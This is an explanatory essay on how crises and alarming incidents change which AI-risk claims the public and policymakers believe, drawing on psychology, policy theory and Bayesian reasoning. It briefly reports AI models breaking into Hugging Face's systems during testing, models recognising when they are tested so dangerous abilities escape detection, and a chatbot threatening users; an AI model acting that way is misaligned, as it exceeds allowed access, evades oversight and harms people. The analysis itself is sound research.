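# How crises change which claims about AI risk the public and policymakers believe

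## What is being asked, and what the words mean

Psychologists, political scientists and researchers in risk communication have long studied how a disaster, an alarming incident or a sudden public warning changes people's beliefs. In particular, they have asked whether frightened people come to prefer simple, confident claims over claims that convey how uncertain things are. Two events in 2026 raised this question about artificial intelligence (AI). In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a rival developer, with a public warning that drew more than 100 million views.

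That warning rests on the belief that AI might end human life, which people who take it seriously word very differently. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a sentence Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the odds above 10% within the next decade. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, had addressed the related worry that AI systems might permanently escape anyone's control. It treated the answer as unknown and presented evidence on both sides.

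These three forecasts differ in timing and outcome. Coxon's deadline is three or four years away and Hubinger's is ten, and a loss of control would not necessarily kill anybody, though some experts think it could end in extinction. A listener could take any of them as the answer to "how dangerous is AI?" and would get a different impression from each.

### Four properties of a claim

Confidence, simplicity, extremity and concreteness are easy to confuse when a claim sounds alarming. A claim is confident if the speaker presents it as certain or nearly so, whatever the evidence for it. It is simple if it has one cause, one outcome and no conditions. Its extremity depends only on how bad the outcome is. It is concrete to the extent that it specifies what will happen, by when, by what route and at what odds, so that someone could later check it.

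Coxon's sentence is simple and about as extreme as a sentence can get, but it is not confident about the outcome, because it says only "could". Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* shows how little people commit to when they use such words. Kent sat on the board that drew up US national intelligence estimates, and in 1951 the board called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The State Department's planners had understood much lower odds, and when Kent asked the other board members what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

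Kent proposed that "possible", and substitutes such as "could" and "might", should mean only that something is neither certain nor impossible, and that analysts should save these words for important matters on which nobody can give odds. He also noted that "could" sometimes describes only a capability, as when an analyst writes that the Soviets could develop a certain radar although nothing suggests that they are doing so. Coxon's sentence can mean either that by 2030 AI systems will be powerful enough to kill everyone, or that there is some chance they will actually do it.

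Coxon did state flatly that AI developers hold this belief. Hubinger is an AI developer, so his reply is good evidence that they do, but much weaker evidence that they are right. A reader who concludes that "insiders admit AI will kill us by 2030" has mistaken certainty about what developers believe for certainty about what will happen.

Hubinger's own claim is just as extreme and nearly as simple, but more concrete because it includes a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week. He wrote that if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This claim is extreme and fairly confident, but it is conditional. Someone could accept it fully and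 still think the danger is small because they expect developers to solve alignment first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses an extreme outcome, loss of control over AI systems, but its account is neither simple nor confident. It gives no date or odds. It says that for control to fail, AI systems would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Researchers can look for each of these conditions. By contrast, Axios described the insiders' warnings as vague and impossible to validate.

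### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Likewise, a claim is calibrated if its stated probability matches how often such claims prove true. Calibration doesn't require hedging or moderate conclusions. Someone who says "certain" only of things that always happen is both confident and calibrated, and a terrible outcome may really have a one-in-ten chance. Confidence is miscalibrated when it is stronger than the evidence supports.

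So Hubinger put an extreme claim in calibrated form. Nobody can check whether the figure is calibrated by counting outcomes, because there is no set of civilisations that built superintelligence to count. The nearest available check is forecast scoring, which measures a forecaster's record on smaller questions that have already been settled. "Above 10%" also has no upper limit, so someone who thinks the probability is 11% and someone who thinks it is 90% could both agree with it.

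A probability alone also leaves out how good its basis is. A ten-sided die lands on seven 10% of the time, and everyone can see why. The basis for estimates about AI is much less clear. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for American intelligence analysts, requires them to give the likelihood of an event and, separately, their confidence in the basis for that judgment. They may not put the two in the same sentence. By that standard, Hubinger's estimate is incomplete because he gave a likelihood but no confidence level.

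The same probability can alarm one listener and reassure another without either making an arithmetic mistake. Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. But the ODNI table of terms for intelligence analysts defines anything from 5% to 20% as "very unlikely", so the same figure can also sound reassuring.

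"We do not know" is also ambiguous. Kent accepted that some things can't be estimated and wanted writers to say so plainly. He was much harder on analysts who used vague words to avoid an estimate that was difficult but possible. Someone who says "we do not know" about AI may be doing either, and nobody can tell which until they explain why they can't estimate the odds.

### What a shock can change

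A shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that raises the sense of threat. It may change the credibility of a claim (how far an audience believes the claim or its source), worry (how uneasy people feel), salience (how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on), or support for a particular policy.

In an invented example, a town lies below an old dam, and its engineers have for years put the chance of a collapse at one in fifty over the next two decades. Ana, who lives there, sees news of a dam bursting in another country. She still believes the engineers' figure, but she sleeps badly, and the dam decides her vote at the next election. She votes against draining the reservoir, as she would have done anyway, because it supplies the town's drinking water. Her worry and the salience of the dam have risen, but her belief and her policy view have not changed. Her brother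 now thinks the dam will probably fail, but he is moving away in the spring, so he isn't worried and votes on taxes.

A poll that asked only whether people were worried would count Ana as a convert and miss her brother. Polls about "concern" over AI have the same weakness, and audience size is an even worse guide to what people believe. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's 100 million views with the roughly one million for a similar warning by Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic that February. The hundredfold difference shows how much attention each warning got, not how many people believed it. Lichtenberg also describes an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible, and adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The reach of Coxon's claim is therefore not evidence for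 or against it.

### What counts as a shock

Political scientists call some events of this kind "focusing events", a term that John Kingdon coined in 1984 and Thomas Birkland later defined more narrowly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Rival theories use the wider term "external shocks", which includes recessions, shifts in public opinion and important court rulings.

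"Shock" in the sense defined above falls between these. It excludes a recession that develops gradually but includes a viral warning. Coxon's post would be a doubtful case for Birkland, because it harmed nobody and the harm it warned of would fall on everyone alike. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not meet the definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and because it spread everywhere over months. They concede that the boundary is not sharp, since the swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 escalated fast enough to reach the political agenda much as a sudden disaster does. The pandemic is best treated as a long period of threat, which makes it good evidence of how people respond to uncertain advice while they are afraid, but weaker evidence of the effects of surprise.

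Because a shock must be "widely noticed", some of what looks like its effect may be an earlier change in opinion that helped it get noticed. Sharma's warning was as sudden as Coxon's, but it hardly counts as a shock because few people saw it. Lichtenberg points out that American opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, months before Coxon resigned.

### Threat and evidence

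Most of the dispute depends on the difference between threat and evidence, which Ana's dam also shows. Threat is what the audience feels. An event is evidence for a claim if it was more likely to happen with the claim true than with the claim false. If the same builder built both dams to the same design in the same decade, Ana learns something about the dam above her town from the collapse abroad. If an earthquake brought down the dam abroad and her region has no earthquakes, the pictures are just as frightening, but she learns nothing about her own risk.

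Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says by how much belief should move:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the event if the claim is true ÷ chance of the event if the claim is false)

Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance holds odds of 1 to 9. If an event is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%, after the event happens. If the event is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10%, however much the event upset the person.

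Coxon's resignation was a strong threat, but its value as evidence depended on what listeners already knew. Axios recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. A person who knew this learned little about AI from one more researcher saying something similar. Millions of others did not know that AI's own builders held such views, and learning it could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk. The critics who told Axios that AI companies hype the danger to lift their valuations were in effect arguing that companies and their staff would issue such warnings whether or not the danger was real, in which case the warnings prove little.

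The July break-in bears on AI more directly because AI systems acted in it. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) holds that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed three similar conditions in February, when its evidence for the relevant behaviour came mostly from experiments. A person who took loss of control more seriously after July was responding to evidence. Extinction is a much stronger claim, and the panel did not make it. The panel also declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

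Evidence can also arrive without a shock. The February survey, a long technical document, reported that AI models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. This is more important evidence about AI than most viral posts contain.

### The question in testable form

When a sudden event makes people feel more threatened, does their belief in a claim that an outcome is certain increase more than their belief in a claim that gives the odds of that outcome? And does their belief in the claim of certainty increase more than the event justifies as evidence?

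The first half of the question requires measuring how many people accept each of two claims before and after a shock. Suppose that before the shock 20% accept "AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years" and 40% accept "the chance is between 10% and 30%". If the figures afterwards are 30% and 50%, both claims have gained 10 points, and people have become more willing to believe in danger generally. If they are 35% and 40%, only the confident claim has gained.

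Even that result would not settle the second half, because an event that really raised the odds would also push some people from "between 10% and 30%" towards "will". To separate fear from learning, a researcher has to compare shocks that provide a lot of evidence with shocks that provide very little, or frighten people with something unrelated to AI and see whether their answers about AI change. Officials seldom answer surveys of this kind, so researchers have to measure their beliefs indirectly, by looking at which claims they repeat, whose advice they act on, and whether they keep or drop the odds attached to that advice.

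## Three answers to the question

Research in several fields suggests three conflicting predictions about which claims people will believe after a shock makes AI more frightening. Some researchers hold the confidence view, that fear and publicity favour whoever sounds surest. Others hold the transparency view, that audiences accept honestly stated odds even in an emergency. Most political scientists who study how laws are made hold the events view, that events and institutions decide the outcome and wording has little effect. Nearly all of these researchers studied other subjects, such as toxic waste and pandemics, so the predictions about AI extend their reasoning and are not their own claims.

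### Shocks favour the confident and simple

The confidence view starts from the need for closure, the wish for any definite answer rather than continued doubt. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, named this need, and he and Donna Webster set out the theory in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996). The need is partly a lasting trait, stronger in some people than in others, and partly a state that circumstances bring on. It leads people to hurry to reach an answer, which Kruglanski and Webster call seizing, and then to hold on to it, which they call freezing.

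In European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2021), Kruglanski reasons that danger increases a person's need for closure because they must decide quickly whether to fight or flee. Tiredness and information that is hard to process also increase this need. News that AI models have broken into a company's systems is both alarming and technical, so it should increase the need for closure in two ways.

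People in this state want closure of any kind, and alarm is only one way to get it. In The Conversation's *3 ways the coronavirus pandemic is changing who we are*, Kruglanski describes some people moving towards denial that anything was wrong and others towards a belief that the end was near. If he is right, both "it is all hype" and "it will kill us all" should gain believers after an AI shock, because either claim ends the discomfort, while an estimate like "somewhere between 10% and 30%" does not.

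People who want a definite answer can get one from the confident experts the media favor. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, sorts forecasters into hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he says hedgehogs make better broadcasting because they offer unequivocal predictions and good sound bites, while foxes fill their sentences with "however" and "although". Producers also want an entertaining hedgehog for each side of a debate. A television discussion of an AI incident cast this way would have one guest who is sure of doom and another who is sure there is nothing to fear. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock adds that the media seek out pundits who can back their confidence with a powerful narrative.

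Pundits who keep getting things wrong can keep their audiences because few people check. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), which Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, opens with *The Economist*'s annual forecasts, which people around the world read avidly and then forget. A response to that essay, Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), quotes the pair's complaint that corporations and governments spend staggering sums on forecasts and little or nothing on finding out whether they are accurate. In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock proposes publishing track records, which might make pundits humbler. This remedy can't be applied to the most extreme claims about AI, because nobody can build a track record on human extinction.

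Experts who never go on television face a similar temptation. The econometrician Charles Manski uses "incredible certitude" to describe reporting a single figure when the evidence doesn't justify one. *The lure of incredible certitude* (Manski, 2019) examines the incentives economists use to excuse this practice and concludes that it has some appeal in limited contexts at most. Manski is writing about research in general and doesn't say that emergencies make the habit worse. But in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, he observes that people had acknowledged the pandemic's uncertainties in words without measuring them well. The public is then left with either a number that looks too exact or an admission of doubt that doesn't help anyone make decisions.

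#### Availability cascades

The last step is repetition, and *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the fullest account of it. The paper starts from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It then describes two ways one person's statement changes what the next person says.

In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Suppose some colleagues are talking about whether AI systems will escape human control. Ben has read an article about the Hugging Face break-in and says they will. Chloe had doubts, but she comes to agree because Ben follows the news more closely than she does. Dev would have dismissed the claim from one person but takes it seriously from two. Erin then hears three people agree, although only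 Ben has looked at any evidence, and that was one article.

Nobody in this office has behaved foolishly. Kuran and Sunstein stress that it can be rational to follow others when investigating for oneself would take too long. The process requires people to differ in how easily others sway them, since otherwise they would all change their minds at once instead of one after another. Because so little information supports the resulting consensus, a small piece of news can overturn it.

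In a reputational cascade, people change what they say to keep the approval of others, whatever they privately think. An official who believes a chemical spill is harmless may express concern anyway to avoid looking weak on the environment. As doubters go quiet, the remaining ones hear less doubt from others and begin to wonder what they have missed, and some eventually stop doubting. An availability cascade combines the two processes, usually after a striking event. People who try to start one by focusing attention on a problem and offering an interpretation of it are called "availability entrepreneurs".

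Confident people have an advantage in cascades. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that five people who insist on something with great confidence and intensity may exert more social pressure than fifty who express mild concern. They add that a person who goes against the dominant opinion has to justify doing so at length, while a person who joins in does not have to explain anything. A calibrated claim about AI nearly always needs some explaining. But a number can spread through a cascade too, and "above 10%" is easy to repeat, so cascades alone would not strongly favour certainty. The confidence view also needs Kruglanski's and Tetlock's steps.

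Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a site where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. After the old canal overflowed in 1976, local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. The Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements but judged that they posed no threat. In 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs began going door to door and went on to make the story national. The state's health commissioner declared a "great and imminent peril", and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

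Scientists soon began suggesting that officials and reporters had exaggerated the danger, but fears kept growing, and anyone who questioned the reports risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 a panel that Carey had set up endorsed none of the claims of serious health effects, but this made no appreciable difference. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, committing $1.6 billion over five years to cleaning up waste sites. By the time Kuran and Sunstein wrote, follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

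The local health department first answered the residents with controlled studies that had found no evidence of leukaemia, but it didn't interpret the figures, and the residents said the numbers had no meaning for them. Their reaction is some evidence that frightened people ignore statistics, but it is at least as good evidence that they ignore statistics nobody has explained.

On this account, the scare over Love Canal went beyond the evidence. To show how a cascade can help a true belief, Kuran and Sunstein imagine that global warming is a serious problem but that people who say so are seen as fanatics. Others who agree keep quiet, so a critical mass for action forms slowly. Campaigners who make it respectable to speak up then do the public a service, even if they manipulate people's attention. The warning that AI could cause extinction may be a similar case, since Lichtenberg writes that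 for years, voicing it in politics could damage a career. A cascade can also lead most of a society to dismiss a grave risk if a powerful sceptic makes worry embarrassing.

The first step in the chain, from fear to a quick and simple answer, may not always hold. *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people who badly wanted certainty worked harder and took in more information when they had no prior knowledge to rely on, or when something had shaken their trust in simple strategies. An unprecedented AI incident might well create either condition, and some frightened people would then read more carefully than before.

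If the confidence view is right, more people should believe flat predictions of catastrophe and flat denials of danger after an AI shock, and fewer should believe claims that give odds. The change should be largest among people who knew least about AI beforehand. It should happen even if the event is not good evidence about AI, because alarm and repetition cause it.

### Audiences accept stated uncertainty

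In *Anxious Politics* (2015), the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian argue that anxiety makes citizens look for information and put more trust in people with relevant expertise, because experts seem able to protect them. They add that anxious people's search for information leans towards threatening news, and that on issues the parties already fight over, such as immigration, trust tends to go to the party that people associate with dealing with the threat. Kruglanski also thinks that frightened people crave reliable information, but he disagrees with Albertson and Gadarian, mainly about what satisfies that craving.

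A Cambridge group around the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the social psychologist Sander van der Linden has argued that speakers can admit uncertainty and keep the public's trust, provided they say how large the uncertainty is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an audience's trust from a communicator's trustworthiness. Since people associate trustworthiness with honesty and openness, a speaker who admits to a margin of error might gain trust. In the group's experiments during COVID-19, giving a numeric range reduced trust in a source little or not at all, while saying only that a figure was uncertain could lower it.

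The difference makes sense if an audience is trying to work out how wrong a speaker could be. A researcher who says "about 10%, and I would be surprised if it were below 2% or above 30%" gives listeners a range. One who says "about 10%, but that is very uncertain" leaves them to guess the range, and some will suspect that the researcher doesn't know it either. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review from the same group, gives examples of people who mention uncertainty without measuring it. One is the juror in *12 Angry Men* who says of a verdict, "We may be wrong," which is honest but gives no idea how much doubt remains.

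On this view, open quarrels between experts do more damage to credibility, because each expert gives the audience a reason to think the other is incompetent or dishonest. Past mistakes also do more damage. If an expert predicts 1,000 deaths and 1,800 people die, the expert looks wrong, whereas a forecast of 500 to 2,000 would have included the actual number. So a confident speaker may gain credibility during a crisis and lose it later. This part of the argument depends on audiences remembering the forecast, and Tetlock complains that they forget.

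Kerr and colleagues suggest that audiences may forgive uncertainty about the future more readily than uncertainty about the present, since nobody can know the future but not knowing the present can look like incompetence. If so, audiences would judge a researcher who can't say whether AI will escape control by 2035 less harshly than a company that can't say which files its models opened last week.

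Public bodies have had to decide whether to risk being this candid. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, faced objections that the public doesn't want to hear about uncertainty and will lose confidence if it does. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* replies that many people do want to know, but acknowledges that the evidence on confidence is mixed. Some officials insist on hearing "safe" or "not safe". The paper argues that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, so once officials have defined that level, scientists can give a plain answer.

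Kruglanski thinks frightened people need somebody to tell them plainly what to do, and EFSA's solution partly meets that need. A regulator can give a definite instruction, such as "do not connect this model to hospital systems", while openly saying that the risk behind it is 10%. That may satisfy people who want clear instructions, even if the outcome remains uncertain.

The Cambridge research is a limited guide to public debate because its participants judged one message at a time, with no rival speaker promising certainty. In a debate, a speaker might keep everyone's trust and still lose the argument to such a rival. The evidence on ranges is also mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another team's finding that people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

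On the transparency view, an AI shock should increase demand for information and give recognised experts a larger audience. Claims that give odds should remain as credible as before or become more so. Officials who say only that nobody knows and experts who contradict one another in public should lose credibility. If AI becomes a partisan issue, however, frightened people may turn to politicians instead of experts.

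### Events and institutions decide

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a proposal that has been hopeless for years can suddenly pass. Kingdon describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for many years, and most are dropped because they look unworkable or conflict with other specialists' values. The political stream consists of the national mood, elections, changes of government and pressure from organised interests.

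A proposal has a serious chance when somebody joins the streams, which usually has to happen during a policy window, a short period when an otherwise politically impossible proposal can pass. A pressing problem or a political change, such as a new government, can open a window. It closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough. Kingdon calls the people who wait for these windows with a proposal ready policy entrepreneurs. They often have the solution first and attach it to whichever problem turns up.

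In a hypothetical case, AI models break into a hospital network. A bill requiring independent tests before release may become law within weeks if it has already passed committee with bipartisan support. But the alarm may lead only to hearings if specialists have agreed on nothing more specific than a wish for international control. How confidently people worded their warnings before the break-in makes little difference.

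Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) applied similar reasoning to focusing events, arguing that they matter largely through how groups use them. After such an event, people who want change gain an audience and fresh evidence, while those who benefit from existing policy try to limit attention to it. A disaster may therefore change little if no organised group is ready to use it.

Love Canal supports part of Kingdon's theory. Kuran and Sunstein report that the EPA had been drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978, but that the publicity was crucial to its passage. So Kingdon's theory helps explain why there was a law to pass, and the cascade helps explain its timing.

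People still have to settle what an event means. Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell call the struggle over this a framing contest in *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), which draws on 15 cases. Some people say that nothing unusual has happened, others that the event threatens existing arrangements, which everyone should now defend, and others that it proves those arrangements have failed. After the July break-in, a developer could say that testing had worked because it exposed a flaw, while a campaigner could say that no company should run such tests unsupervised. The outcome depends partly on circumstances, such as how close an election is and what reputation officeholders already had. But a frame is also a simple story, and people who tell it confidently may do better, so style plays some role even here.

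People's values also affect how they interpret an incident. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, treat risk regulation as partly a way of endorsing one contested cultural vision over another. If they are right, someone who distrusts large companies and someone who favors technical progress will draw different lessons from the same break-in, no matter who reports it or how carefully.

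Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's post reached far more people than an earlier one by Jan Leike because the timing was right in 2026. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a public complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical, but Leike's quoted complaint is about a company's priorities, whereas Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a more receptive public from the effect of a simpler and more extreme claim.

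#### How far belief should move

A sharp rise in belief after an incident may also be what the evidence warrants. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the claim that developers will permanently lose control of an AI system within ten years. Then an incident occurs that is three times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule:

odds before = 5 to 95 = 1 to 19

odds after = 3 × (1 to 19) = 3 to 19

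probability after = 3 ÷ 22 ≈ 14%

This person's belief has nearly tripled without any error. The same incident should take someone from 1% to about 3%, and someone else from 25% to 50%. If a pollster asks whether loss of control is more likely than not, everyone who started between 25% and 50% will now say yes. The headline will be a jump in the number of people who expect disaster, although each of them raised their odds by the same reasonable factor.

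To show that a shock raised belief in confident claims more than it justified, a researcher would need to find people's beliefs moving further than this. Going from 5% to 90% would be justified only by an event 171 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A cascade could push people that far by leading them to count one event repeatedly. For example, someone who hears about the same break-in from five friends has only one piece of evidence, but if they triple their odds each time, they will go from 5% to about 93%.

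The ratio of three is a judgment. Someone who thinks tests of hacking ability will occasionally go wrong whether or not AI is controllable in the long run might put the ratio at one and stay at 5%. Much of a framing contest is in effect an argument about this ratio, though the people involved seldom describe it that way.

People who hold the events view should therefore expect an AI shock to raise belief in danger roughly in proportion to what the event reveals, and to raise belief in confident and calibrated warnings alike. They should expect new laws mainly where proposals and allies were already in place. They should also expect even the loudest warning to achieve nothing if it comes at the wrong moment.

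### Whether a "warning shot" can be recognised

Many people who work on AI safety have hoped for a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but not to cause catastrophe. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that this idea is circular. People say they will take a risk seriously once there has been a warning shot, but they count an incident as a warning shot only if it persuades them. Otherwise, they can dismiss it as a minor bug that the company soon patches.

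He expects the early incidents to be easy to dismiss. A weak system that tries to manipulate somebody will probably do it badly, and people will find it funny. People also draw opposite conclusions from near misses. No city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, despite several close calls, and some people conclude that the world has been very lucky while others conclude that the danger was never great. Each incident that ends without disaster can make the next one seem more normal.

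The objection holds against anyone who identifies warning shots by the alarm they caused and then reports that warning shots cause alarm. Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing incidents according to what the AI system did and what harm followed, before they look at how people reacted. Branwen also assumes that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, but an incident can do real, limited harm, as a break-in at another company does. Such harm is harder to dismiss than a chatbot's threats. Surveys and legislative records can help show whether it persuades anyone.

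### Where the views part

The three views agree that shocks attract attention. They disagree on these points, each of which evidence could settle at least in part:

- **What threat makes people want.** Kruglanski expects frightened people to want an answer, and to want it quickly. Albertson and Gadarian expect them to look for information and for somebody qualified to explain it.
- **Whether confidence pays.** On the confidence view a forecaster who sounds sure gains an audience and seldom suffers for being wrong. On the transparency view the mistakes catch up with them.
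- **Which uncertainty costs trust.** If any admission of doubt puts people off, a range should do as badly as a vague disclaimer. The Cambridge researchers expect the disclaimer to do worse.
- **Whether the evidence in a shock matters.** An alarming event that reveals almost nothing about AI should still move beliefs if fear and repetition are at work. If people are learning from events, it should move them very little.
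- **What officials respond to.** A minister under pressure may act on the adviser who sounds surest, or on whichever proposal was ready when the window opened.
- **How long the effect lasts.** Freezing implies that beliefs which people form in a crisis persist, as American worries about waste sites did for years after Love Canal. Kingdon's windows close quickly, so whatever has not passed by then will probably have to wait for the next shock.

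## Whether threat makes people want certainty

The confidence view holds only if danger makes people want a definite answer. Psychologists have tested this mostly with terrorism, plane crashes and thoughts of death. They have good evidence that some people want certainty more than others, but much less evidence that a frightening event makes everybody else want it too.

### How need for closure works

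According to *Motivated closing of the mind*, people with a strong need for closure seize on an early answer and then freeze on it, so the order in which they hear things matters. Suppose Farid hears on the radio that criminals used an AI tool to break into Hugging Face. If he badly wants closure, he accepts this and stops listening. When he later reads that OpenAI's own test models did it, he assumes the newspaper has garbled the story. If he had heard the reports in the opposite order, he would believe the true one just as stubbornly.

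Psychologists measure the need for closure, or the desire for a definite answer, with a questionnaire that Webster and Kruglanski published in 1994. People rate how far they agree with statements about order, predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity and closed-mindedness, and their average answer measures the need as a lasting trait. To raise it for half an hour, experimenters make noise, set a deadline, tire people out or promise them a more enjoyable task afterwards. *A Source for All Seasons?* (Sheveland, 2012), a doctoral thesis that Kruglanski supervised, lists these methods and two that lower the need, but does not list danger. The two that lower it are holding people accountable for their answer and making them afraid of getting it wrong.

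People who want closure can either work hard or give up early, depending on whether they have an easy way out. Kossowska and colleagues gave participants 25 reasoning problems. After finishing six, participants could press a button to declare their goal achieved and stop. Those with a high need for closure put in less effort and did worse than the others. When the researchers removed the button, people with a high need for closure worked harder and did better than the others. A slogan such as "it's all hype" is a little like the button, because it lets people stop thinking early.

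Intolerance of uncertainty is a lasting tendency to find unknown outcomes distressing, which clinical psychologists study in people who worry chronically. It differs from need for closure, which is a desire to settle what to think. Suppose every expert agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 2%. Someone with a strong need for closure could in principle be content with that answer, but someone who can't tolerate uncertainty might still be distressed because they wouldn't know whether the catastrophe would happen. In practice the two traits are hard to separate. The closure questionnaire used in *Need for Closure and Perceived Threat as Bases of Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (De keersmaecker, Roets and colleagues, 2017) includes the statement "I don't like situations that are uncertain", which people with either trait would agree with.

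### Terrorism and the wish for closure

*Need for closure and the social response to terrorism* (Orehek et al., 2010), the most direct test of Kruglanski's idea, found in five studies that reminders of terrorist attacks raised people's need for closure. It also found that the need for closure may make people identify more with their own group, think worse of outsiders and support tough, decisive counterterrorism policies. But a person can want a decisive leader without becoming more convinced that another attack is certain. Reminders of attacks are also evidence that attacks happen, so some of the added support for tough policies may be a reasonable response.

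Members of Kossowska's research group asked people about their anxiety and religious beliefs in the weeks before the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, then asked the same people again within a week afterwards. Anxiety had risen, and so had orthodox belief, which treats doctrine as beyond question. A more open kind of faith had not changed. This is the pattern that the confidence view predicts, in which people move towards the certain version of a belief but not the qualified one. However, the study had no comparison group that was unaware of the attacks, and people don't test their faith against events as they might test a forecast.

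De keersmaecker and colleagues surveyed 588 Dutch adults in October 2010, and 463 of them again in November 2011, about threats to society and right-wing authoritarianism, which combines respect for obedience and convention with hostility to people who break the rules. Among those who saw little threat in 2010, a higher need for closure predicted more authoritarian views a year later, even after controlling for initial authoritarianism (a coefficient of 0.16). Among those who saw a lot of threat, need for closure did not predict later authoritarian views (−0.01). People with a low need for closure who felt threatened had become about as authoritarian as those with a high need.

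The data are consistent with threat raising everybody's need for closure, but the researchers measured that need only in 2010, so they can't show that threat raised it. Causation also seems to run the other way, since people with more authoritarian views in 2010 went on to see more threat in 2011.

Researchers disagree about who reacts most. *The Closing of Open Minds*, by Brizi, Mannetti and Kruglanski, reports three studies in which thinking about uncertainty increased discrimination against outsiders only among people with a low need for closure. People with a high need discriminated anyway. In Poland, Golec de Zavala and colleagues (2010) found nearly the opposite: conservatives with a high need for closure were more hostile towards Arabs and Muslims, but only if they believed the country was under threat of Islamist attacks. If Brizi and colleagues are right, an AI shock would most affect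 people who normally tolerate open questions. If the Polish result is the better guide, the shock would mainly affect people who already disliked open questions.

### Which answer people settle on

Conspiracy theories offer simple, complete answers to people who want closure. *Addicted to answers* (Marchlewska, Cichocka and Kossowska, 2017) measured need for closure in 245 Polish internet users, who then read an article about European Union (EU) funding for refugees in Poland. Some saw comments below it alleging that the EU wanted to cause chaos and take control of the country, while others saw approving comments. Among those who saw the allegations, each extra point of need for closure, on a six-point scale, was associated with 0.97 points more belief in a conspiracy. Among those who saw approving comments, the increase was 0.29 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

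In the next study, 455 people answered questions about one of two plane crashes. A Malaysia Airlines flight had vanished in 2014 with 239 people on board, and nobody knew why. A Germanwings flight had crashed in the Alps in 2015, and the media had reported within days that a pilot crashed it deliberately. Among participants who also read comments blaming Russia, a higher need for closure went with more belief in a conspiracy about the unexplained crash (0.39 per point) and less belief in one about the explained crash (−0.44). People who wanted an answer seem to have accepted the official one when it existed and otherwise believed the one suggested in the comments.

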